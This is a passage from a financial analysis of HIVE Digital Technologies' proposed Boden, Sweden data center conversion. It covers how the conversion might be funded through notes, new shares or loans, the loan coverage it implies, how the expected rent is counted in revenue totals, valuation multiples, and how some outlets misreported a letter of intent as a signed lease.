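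In August, Kilic said that HIVE took in about $850,000 a day and spent about $690,000 a day running the company. At that pace it would have a surplus of $58 million a year, enough to cover its $40 million share of the Boden conversion in about eight months. But the surplus doesn't account for the cost of new equipment, and a miner has to keep replacing its machines. The surplus also depends on the price of Bitcoin. Mining revenue minus HIVE's whole electricity bill fell from about $44 million in the September quarter of 2025 to about $30 million a year later, based on figures from Basis Desk.

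### Is Boden part of the $493 million plan?

Basis Desk lists land, GPUs and data centers among the uses of the $493 million that HIVE may spend on AI computing over 36 months. It gives a figure of about $35 million for converting HIVE's Toronto site, but no figure for Boden.

The $200 million conversion probably isn't included, because HIVE's other commitments would use up most of the money. The GPU cluster for the customer that signed in August costs about $185 million. The Cohere cluster is slightly larger, with 2,304 GPUs, and would cost $211 million at the same price per chip. Together, the two clusters and the Toronto conversion would cost $431 million, leaving $62 million. Cohere's chips are an older model, but even if they cost a fifth less, only about $104 million would be left. Boden could fit only if HIVE didn't count the GPU costs it covers by borrowing.

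HIVE has already spent $145.3 million of the planned spending. If Boden is a separate project, HIVE still has to pay the remaining $348 million, plus $200 million for the conversion. The October loan could cover $129 million of that.

### Exchangeable notes

HIVE raised about $115 million from exchangeable notes in April and $130 million in June. Holders can swap the notes for HIVE shares at a set price. If the shares never reach that price, HIVE has to repay the debt in cash.

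In the June sale, HIVE first planned to sell $100 million of notes and give the buyers an option on another $15 million, according to The Energy Mag's *HIVE Lines Up Swedish AI Lease as It Seeks $100 Million*. HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE Announces Upsizing and Pricing of Private Offering of US$115 Million* (2026) raised the base amount to $115 million. The final total of $130 million suggests that the buyers used their option too. A Bermuda subsidiary issued the notes, which come due in 2031, and HIVE guarantees them. No building or equipment secures them.

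The notes have a cost even though they pay no interest and Holmes described them in August as having "0 cost of capital for interest payments". At an interest rate of 9%, a promise to pay $245 million in five years is worth about $159 million today. The buyers therefore paid roughly $86 million for the chance to profit if HIVE's shares rose, and any such profit would come at the expense of existing shareholders.

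HIVE spent some of the proceeds on capped calls to limit that expense. These contracts pay HIVE cash if its share price rises above the exchange price, up to a cap. Kilic gave figures of $4.92 for the April notes and $8.53 for the June notes, which appear to be the caps. If holders could exchange the June notes at $5 a share, they would receive 26 million new shares, almost 10% of the number that existed in June. If the share price then reached $8.53, the capped calls would pay HIVE about $92 million, enough to offset the noteholders' gain. HIVE's other shareholders would bear the cost of any rise above $8.53.

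With the shares at $1.81 in November, HIVE has more reason to worry about repaying the notes than about dilution.

None of the money from the June notes seems to be meant for Boden. Holmes said it was "not earmarked for Sweden" and would go toward the fastest route to revenue, particularly the partnership with Bell. Holmes may have been thinking of the Swedish tax dispute, which came up earlier in the same speech, but Kilic also said that the notes had funded the purchase of GPUs for the August contract. HIVE could sell more notes for Boden, but after such a fall in the share price, investors would probably want interest or a lower exchange price.

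### New shares

HIVE can also raise money through an at-the-market program, in which a broker gradually sells new shares on the stock exchange at the current price. HIVE never has to repay this money, but each existing share then represents a smaller part of the company.

HIVE would have to sell about 22 million new shares at $1.81 each to raise $40 million, which would reduce existing shareholders' stake to 92.5%. To raise $200 million, it would have to sell about 110 million shares, which would reduce their stake to 71%. These figures are optimistic, because selling so many shares would probably push the price down. In June, HIVE also had about 22 million warrants, options and restricted share units outstanding, which could become shares.

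This is a poor time for HIVE to sell shares. In August, when it was worth about $800 million, it could have raised $40 million with fewer than 14 million shares. Kilic wanted the share price to rise before HIVE used equity to buy equipment, but the price fell. HIVE seems to have sold few shares over the summer, since its loss of $78.7 million, or 29 cents a share, implies an average of about 271 million shares, the same number as at the end of June. It may still be able to sell more, because it linked its October loan announcement to a prospectus supplement from 16 June.

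A deposit from the customer would avoid this dilution. But if the deposit is an advance on the rent, HIVE will collect less rent later. For example, a $45 million deposit credited evenly over 10 years would reduce the rent HIVE collects by $4.5 million a year. A refundable deposit would not reduce the rent, but HIVE would need enough cash to return it at the end of the lease.

### A loan or a bond

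HIVE prefers to issue corporate bonds after it signs the lease, according to Basis Desk. The main alternative is a project loan to the company that owns the building.

A project lender normally pays out a loan in stages as the builder completes the work, so the borrower pays interest only on what it has drawn. If HIVE borrowed $160 million at 9% and drew it evenly over a year, the interest would be about $7 million. With a bond, HIVE would receive all the money on the first day and owe $14.4 million in interest for the same year, though it could earn some interest on the unspent cash. Bondholders usually supervise the borrower less closely than project lenders do, and the borrower often repays no principal until the bond matures.

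A $160 million bond for Boden would be small. TeraWulf's bond for its Fluidstack project was 20 times as large. Lawyers, bankers and rating agencies cost almost as much for a small bond as for a big one, and investors may want extra interest for a bond that would be hard to resell. Companies often sell bonds of this size in Stockholm and Oslo, so HIVE might do better there than in New York.

TeraWulf had Google's guarantee and still paid 7.75%, so HIVE may be limited in how much interest it can save. Even with a strict lease, a rate of 6% would be a very good result for a small company that has never finished a conversion like this one.

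### What BUZZ HPC paid in October

BUZZ HPC's $129 million loan, at a fixed 9.0%, is the best evidence of HIVE's current borrowing costs. According to HIVE Digital Technologies, the loan covers 80% of the project's cost, so the total should be about $161 million. A promotional article in German, *129 Millionen US-Dollar für KI-Rechenleistung* (2026), describes the loan as funding for a new computing cluster.

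BUZZ HPC had two clusters on the way, one for Cohere and one for the customer that signed in August. The August cluster costs $185 million, so a $129 million loan would cover only 70% of it. Either the loan is for the Cohere cluster, or the lender left out some of the costs when it calculated the 80%.

If the loan is for the August contract, it should lower expectations for the financing terms at Boden. HIVE describes the August customer as investment-grade too, yet BUZZ HPC has to pay 9% on the loan even with a signed contract and a large deposit.

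A loan on a building could be cheaper and run for longer than a loan on GPUs, because a data center and its grid connection keep their value much longer. At 9% interest, each $1 million borrowed would take about $309,000 a year to repay with a four-year GPU loan and about $156,000 with a 10-year building loan.

But Boden also has risks that GPUs do not. A lender can resell GPUs almost anywhere but would find few buyers for a half-converted hangar in northern Sweden. GPUs start earning soon after they arrive, whereas Boden needs at least nine months of work first. HIVE may therefore pay 9% interest or more during construction, then replace the loan with a cheaper one once the customer has moved in.

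### Could the rent repay the debt?

Lenders divide the money left from the rent each year by the payment due on the debt to get the debt service coverage ratio. At 1.0, that money just covers the payment. Lenders usually want a higher ratio, often 1.2 to 1.5, in case something goes wrong.

This example for Boden assumes that:

- the conversion costs $200 million, of which HIVE borrows $160 million;
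- the loan has a fixed rate of 9%, and HIVE repays it in 10 equal yearly payments, the first of them a year after the rent starts;
- the rent is $45 million a year and does not rise;
- the customer pays for electricity, and HIVE keeps 85% of the rent after its other costs.

HIVE would have $38.3 million a year to cover a yearly payment of $24.9 million, a ratio of 1.53. It would keep $13.3 million a year before tax and recover its own $40 million in about three years.

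The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Debt when the rent starts | Yearly payment | Left from the rent | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $160 million | $24.9 million | $38.3 million | 1.53 |
| Interest rate of 6% | $160 million | $21.7 million | $38.3 million | 1.76 |
| Interest rate of 7.75%, as for TeraWulf | $160 million | $23.6 million | $38.3 million | 1.62 |
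| Rent starts six months late | $167 million | $26.1 million | $38.3 million | 1.47 |
| Conversion costs 25% more | $200 million | $31.2 million | $38.3 million | 1.23 |
| Rent at the rate AMD pays Riot | $160 million | $24.9 million | $26.4 million | 1.06 |

A 25% cost overrun would affect HIVE more than the interest rate, which Kilic emphasizes. Cutting the rate from 9% to 6% would save HIVE $3.2 million a year, while the overrun would add $6.2 million to the yearly payment if the lender covered 80% of the extra cost. If the lender refused, HIVE would have to put in $90 million instead of $40 million.

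A six-month delay looks mild in the table because the lender adds the $7.2 million of unpaid interest to the debt. Many lenders would instead want HIVE to pay it in cash while the site was earning nothing. HIVE might also owe the customer compensation.

A low rent and having to pay for the electricity would do the most damage. At AMD's rate, HIVE would have only about $1.5 million a year left after the loan payment, and few lenders would accept so thin a margin. If they wanted a ratio of 1.4, HIVE could borrow only about $121 million and would have to find the other $79 million itself. Paying for the electricity would be at least as bad, because it would leave HIVE with roughly $25 million of a $45 million rent, almost exactly the loan payment.

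Problems could also occur together. If the conversion cost 25% more, the rent started six months late and the customer paid $128 per kilowatt (the average rate implied by HIVE's own targets), the money left from the rent would barely cover the yearly payment.

A bond could lower HIVE's payments in the early years but raise them later. If HIVE paid only interest on a five-year bond of $160 million, it would owe $14.4 million a year and could keep almost $24 million. But it would still owe the full $160 million halfway through a 10-year lease. Repaying that over the remaining five years at 9% would take $41 million a year, more than the rent would leave. HIVE would have to save some of the early income or find new lenders willing to rely on the customer renewing.

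HIVE would also have to repay up to $245 million of exchangeable notes in 2031. If the rent started at the beginning of 2028, Boden would have earned HIVE only about $40 million after loan payments by the end of 2030. The Boden lender will therefore want the building held in a separate company with its own bank accounts, so that the lender can still collect the rent if HIVE cannot repay the noteholders.

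### Lenders and customers waiting for each other

When an analyst asked in August about the large project near Toronto, Kilic said that companies typically need a signed customer before they can sell a corporate bond. Without a signed customer in Boden, investors would be betting that HIVE could fill an expensive building in a small northern town.

The customer, meanwhile, would have to order more than $900 million of GPUs for a building that HIVE cannot yet pay for. If the financing fell through after the customer signed, it would have nowhere to install the chips.

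The usual solution is for the lender to do its checks early and issue a commitment letter, in which it promises to lend if the final lease matches terms it has already approved. HIVE could show this letter to the customer and sign the lease and the loan on the same day. Lenders charge for this commitment, and a fee of 1% to 2% on $160 million would be $1.6 million to $3.2 million. A cheaper solution is a lease that takes effect only if HIVE raises the money by a certain date, but the customer might be unwilling to order chips before the lease takes effect.

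Basis Desk reported in November that a lender's consultant had visited Boden, which is consistent with the lender checking the project early. Such consultants are usually engineers who check whether the power supply is adequate and the budget and schedule are realistic. The visit doesn't commit the lender to anything and costs very little compared with the loan.

HIVE's GPU financing gives some idea of how long the next steps might take. In early August, Kilic visited Bell's data center in Merritt, British Columbia, with a lender that was considering financing GPUs there. HIVE announced the BUZZ HPC loan in late October, less than three months later. The loan may have come from a different lender, and Boden will probably take longer in any case, because it doesn't have a finished building like Bell's or signed customers like BUZZ HPC's.

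HIVE could also reassure the customer by spending its own $40 million first, perhaps on transformers and generators. Lenders often require this anyway, because a borrower with its own money in a project is less likely to abandon it. But $40 million is almost a fifth of the cash HIVE held in June.

### How outsiders would see the money arrive

HIVE would have to report a large loan or bond on Form 8-K, which should give the amount, interest rate and repayment date. A guarantee from HIVE itself would also matter to investors. Lenders often ask the parent company to promise to pay for cost overruns until the building is finished, and that could cost HIVE far more than its original $40 million.

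A mortgage on the building would appear in Sweden's land register. Sweden charges a 2% tax on new mortgages, so a mortgage for the full $160 million would cost HIVE $3.2 million in tax. HIVE might avoid some of this tax if the lender accepts a smaller mortgage and takes the shares of the company that owns the building as additional security.

New share sales are easier to miss because HIVE can make them a little at a time, but they would show up in the share count it reports each quarter. If that count rises well above 271 million before HIVE announces a loan, shareholders may already be paying for part of the conversion.

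## How the deal is counted in HIVE's figures

HIVE includes the expected Boden rent in some of the totals it gives investors, although it has no lease there. The company publishes four kinds of revenue figure for its AI business, all stated as yearly rates. They differ in how much has to happen before HIVE receives the money.

### Running, contracted, hoped for and targeted

Basis Desk reported all four figures in November:

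| Figure | Yearly rate | What HIVE still has to do to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Running now | about $40 million | Keep its GPUs rented at current prices |
| Contracted, including what is running | $185 million | Install two more GPU clusters and hand them over |
| Boden letter of intent | $45 million | Sign the lease, raise the money and convert the building |
| Target for the end of 2028 | $700 million | Find customers and money for several more data centers |

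These figures overlap, so they can't be added together. The $185 million includes the $40 million, and the $700 million includes the other three. About $470 million of the target, or two thirds, is not covered by a contract or a published letter of intent.

Of the $145 million a year that HIVE has under contract but is not yet earning, $75 million is from the Cohere deal and $70 million is from the August cloud contract. The amount not yet being earned was the same in August, when Crowdfund Insider's *HIVE Digital Technologies Secures 5-Yr AI Cloud Agreement* reported a contracted total of roughly $180 million, of which HIVE was already earning around $35 million. HIVE therefore seems to have added about $5 million of smaller business since then, but had not started either large cluster by November.

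Kilic said in August that both clusters would go live in the last quarter of 2026. That schedule is tight because BUZZ HPC signed the October loan with nine weeks of the year left, and Sterling (2026), in *HIVE's BUZZ HPC Borrows $129 Million Against a $225 Million AI Contract*, reports that the loan is for the Cohere chips. If both clusters start on time, the running figure should be close to $185 million when HIVE reports its December quarter.

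Boden would take much longer. HIVE would count the $45 million in its contracted total from the day it signed the lease, a year or more before contractors finished rebuilding the site.

Even a running rate can differ from revenue in the accounts. HIVE's computing revenue was $8.8 million in the September quarter, or about $35 million a year. That is below the $40 million rate, probably because some GPUs started work during or after the quarter. Rates can also fall without anyone breaking a contract. According to Quartr's *HIVE Digital Technologies (HIVE) Q2 2026 earnings summary*, HIVE's mining revenue was approaching $400 million a year in late 2025. By August 2026, Kilic put it at $275 million.

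### From $155 million to $225 million in two days

HIVE added the Boden rent to two different totals in August. It reported $110 million of running and contracted cloud revenue in its 15 August results. Pulse 2.0 reported that Kilic added the $45 million from Boden and called the sum a "pipeline" of about $155 million. On 17 August, HIVE announced the new $70 million-a-year cloud contract, which raised the cloud total to $180 million. Kilic told analysts that Boden would bring this to $225 million of "contracted" revenue once HIVE announced the signed lease.

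Both sums are correct, and Kilic stated the condition. But Kilic also compared them with HIVE's target of $200 million in GPU cloud revenue by the end of 2026, which Boden cannot help meet because its revenue would come from colocation. Kilic said the $155 million gave HIVE a clear path to that target, and that $225 million would mean "blowing past" it. Without Boden, HIVE was $90 million short on 15 August and $20 million short two days later. It planned to close most or all of the remaining gap with another 500 GPUs in Quebec.

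Quartr's summary lists an older target of $225 million from AI cloud and colocation by the end of 2026. Kilic reached the same amount in August by including Boden, but Boden cannot earn any rent by the end of 2026, whether or not HIVE signs the lease.

### What the $700 million contains

The target for 2028 is $200 million from GPU cloud and $500 million from 325 megawatts of colocation. HIVE already has contracts for most of the cloud part, so nearly all the growth has to come from colocation, for which it has signed no leases.

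The average is only $128 per kilowatt-month mainly because of the large project near Toronto. Kilic said that site would earn over $360 million a year from its 240 megawatts, or about $125 per kilowatt-month instead of the $160 mentioned on the same call. The rest adds up at $150:

- New Brunswick, 50 megawatts: $90 million
- Big Boden, 25 megawatts: $45 million
- the Toronto airport site and the smaller Boden site, 5 megawatts each: $18 million

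With Toronto's $360 million, the total is $513 million. The low average is therefore weak evidence that HIVE expects less than $150 at Boden.

Boden makes up 6% of the $700 million target, and the large Toronto project makes up more than half. To meet the target, HIVE would have to finish and fill all three of the Toronto project's 80-megawatt phases in 2028, the year it expects to start the first computers there. At the $8 million per megawatt that HIVE expects to spend in Boden, 325 megawatts would cost $2.6 billion, more than five times what the company was worth in November. If HIVE reached an annual rate of $700 million only in December 2028, its revenue for the whole year would be much lower.

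### When the rent would appear in the accounts

HIVE would probably report the Boden rent as part of its high-performance computing revenue, which so far comes from GPU cloud. If it did not list colocation separately, outsiders could look for signs of the rent in an increase of about $11 million a quarter that could not be attributed to a new GPU cluster.

Reported revenue could also differ from the rent HIVE collects. HIVE follows US accounting rules, which generally require a landlord to spread fixed rent increases evenly over the lease. If the rent averaged $45 million and rose 3% a year, HIVE would report $45 million in the first full year but collect about $39 million. Its cash flow statement would help show the difference. Increases tied to inflation would instead count as revenue when they happen.

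A deposit would not count as revenue when HIVE received it. If the customer paid some rent in advance, HIVE would record the money as a liability first, then as revenue over the period it covered.

### Is Boden worth nearly $500 million?

Kilic used the August totals to argue that HIVE's shares were too cheap. The method was to multiply each type of revenue by the ratio at which investors valued similar companies, based on the revenue forecast for them two years ahead. For cloud, Kilic used about 5.5, citing CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN. For colocation, the multiple was almost 11, based on companies such as TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8. Together with mining, this gave HIVE an enterprise value of $2 billion:

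- cloud: $180 million × 5.5 = $990 million
- Boden: $45 million × 11 = $495 million
- mining: the remaining $515 million or so, a little under twice its yearly revenue

Boden would bring in 9% of the revenue in this calculation but account for a quarter of the value.

Rent can reasonably be valued more highly than mining income. A creditworthy tenant with a long lease has to pay regardless of the price of Bitcoin, and the building and its grid connection should still be useful when the lease ends. If HIVE kept $44 million of its $45 million a year, as it might with a triple-net lease, a buyer who paid $495 million for the finished site would earn about 9% a year.

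But the companies Kilic chose had signed leases, some with a guarantee from Google, while HIVE has only a letter. The length of the lease matters too. A flat rent of $45 million a year adds up to $450 million over 10 years, so a buyer who paid $495 million would lose money unless the rent increased or the site kept earning afterward. Hut 8's leases at Beacon Point run for 15 years and, with increases of 3% a year, would bring in more than 18 times the first year's rent.

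Like Kilic's values per megawatt, this multiple leaves out the $200 million that construction would cost, which reduces what shareholders gain whether HIVE pays with debt or its own cash. The next table compares Kilic's multiples with a more cautious method, which counts only the income from a 10-year lease and discounts it because most of the money arrives years later. It assumes a yearly income of $38.3 million after running costs, as in the loan example, and HIVE's 271 million shares.

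| Method | Value of the finished site | Gain after the conversion | Gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 times the rent | $495 million | $295 million | $1.09 |
| 8 times the rent | $360 million | $160 million | $0.59 |
| 10 years of income, discounted at 6% a year | $282 million | $82 million | $0.30 |
| 10 years of income, discounted at 9% a year | $246 million | $46 million | $0.17 |

The multiple of 8 comes from Kilic's "base case" for the $700 million target, which valued HIVE at $5.2 billion.

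Subtracting the full $200 million may be too much in the rows that use multiples, because TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 have also had data centers to finish, and investors presumably allowed for those costs when they priced the shares. The last two rows are probably too low, because they include no value for the building after 10 years. Even so, Boden looks more likely to add tens of cents to each HIVE share than a dollar. At a rent as low as AMD's, 10 years of income discounted at 9% would be worth $169 million, less than the conversion costs.

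Multiples can also change quickly. Later on the August call, Kilic said the cloud multiple was trending toward 3.5. Using 3.5 instead of 5.5 would cut the $2 billion valuation by $360 million.

### What investors and analysts made of it

Investors have not accepted Kilic's valuation. HIVE's shares were worth about $800 million in total in August. Basis Desk gave a price of $1.81 per share around the time of the November results, which puts the total at about $490 million, slightly less than Boden alone would be worth at Kilic's multiple.

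The shares have fallen further over a longer period. HIVE was worth C$1.09 billion (roughly US$780 million) on 14 November 2025, according to the stock data published with HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE Delivers Record Q2 with 285% Revenue Growth* (2025). It was worth about the same in August 2026, but it had issued around 33 million more shares in between, so each share was worth less.

The missing lease may have contributed to the drop since August, but this can't be determined from the share price alone. Bitcoin's price doesn't seem to explain the drop, since it was about $74,000 on 10 November, slightly above its average for the September quarter. HIVE's shares are also unusually volatile, and Holmes told analysts that a 23% move over 10 days was "a nonevent".

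On the August call, Joe Vafi of Canaccord praised HIVE's new cloud contract, and Brendler of Rosenblatt said the company was "executing pretty well" in a tough market. None of the analysts challenged the multiples on the call, but several asked where the money would come from. Brett Knoblauch of Cantor asked how HIVE would fund the large Toronto site before it had a tenant, and Mike Colonnese of H.C. Wainwright asked about total spending for the rest of the year. These questions matter because the valuation leaves out construction costs.

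Lincoln (2026) reported in *HIVE Digital Technologies Ltd. $HIVE Shares Purchased by Situational Awareness LP* that Situational Awareness, an AI-focused fund, increased its stake by 169% in the second quarter, to 9.1 million shares, or about 3.4% of the company. The purchase, made before the price fell, shows confidence in HIVE but probably has little to do with the Boden rent, because the quarter ended less than a week after HIVE announced the letter of intent and the $45 million figure did not appear until August.

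### How a letter became a lease

Simply Wall St's headline, *HIVE Digital Technologies (TSX:HIVE) Signs 10 Year Sweden Lease*, was wrong, but the mistake is easy to understand because HIVE did sign something in June. The trading platform Webull carried an article under the same title. It said "the Sweden lease" gave HIVE a clearer path to contracted AI revenue, and it advised readers to watch how quickly HIVE converted the site. That advice was premature because the next step was still to sign the lease.

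The article mentioned HIVE's continuing losses and the risk of dilution, and warned that delays or cost overruns in its AI projects could make both worse. But the headline described a lease of up to 10 years as a 10-year lease, and a letter as a contract. The correct information was available, since TheEnergyMag had reported both points accurately on the day of the announcement.

Accurate figures can also be misleading. *KI-Umsatz wächst um 70,7%* (2026), a German advertisement for HIVE's November results, put the 70.7% growth in AI revenue in its headline, although HIVE's total revenue had fallen 2.7% from a year earlier.

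On the August call, Kilic correctly introduced the Boden deal as a letter of intent, but later called it "that lease, which was announced in June".
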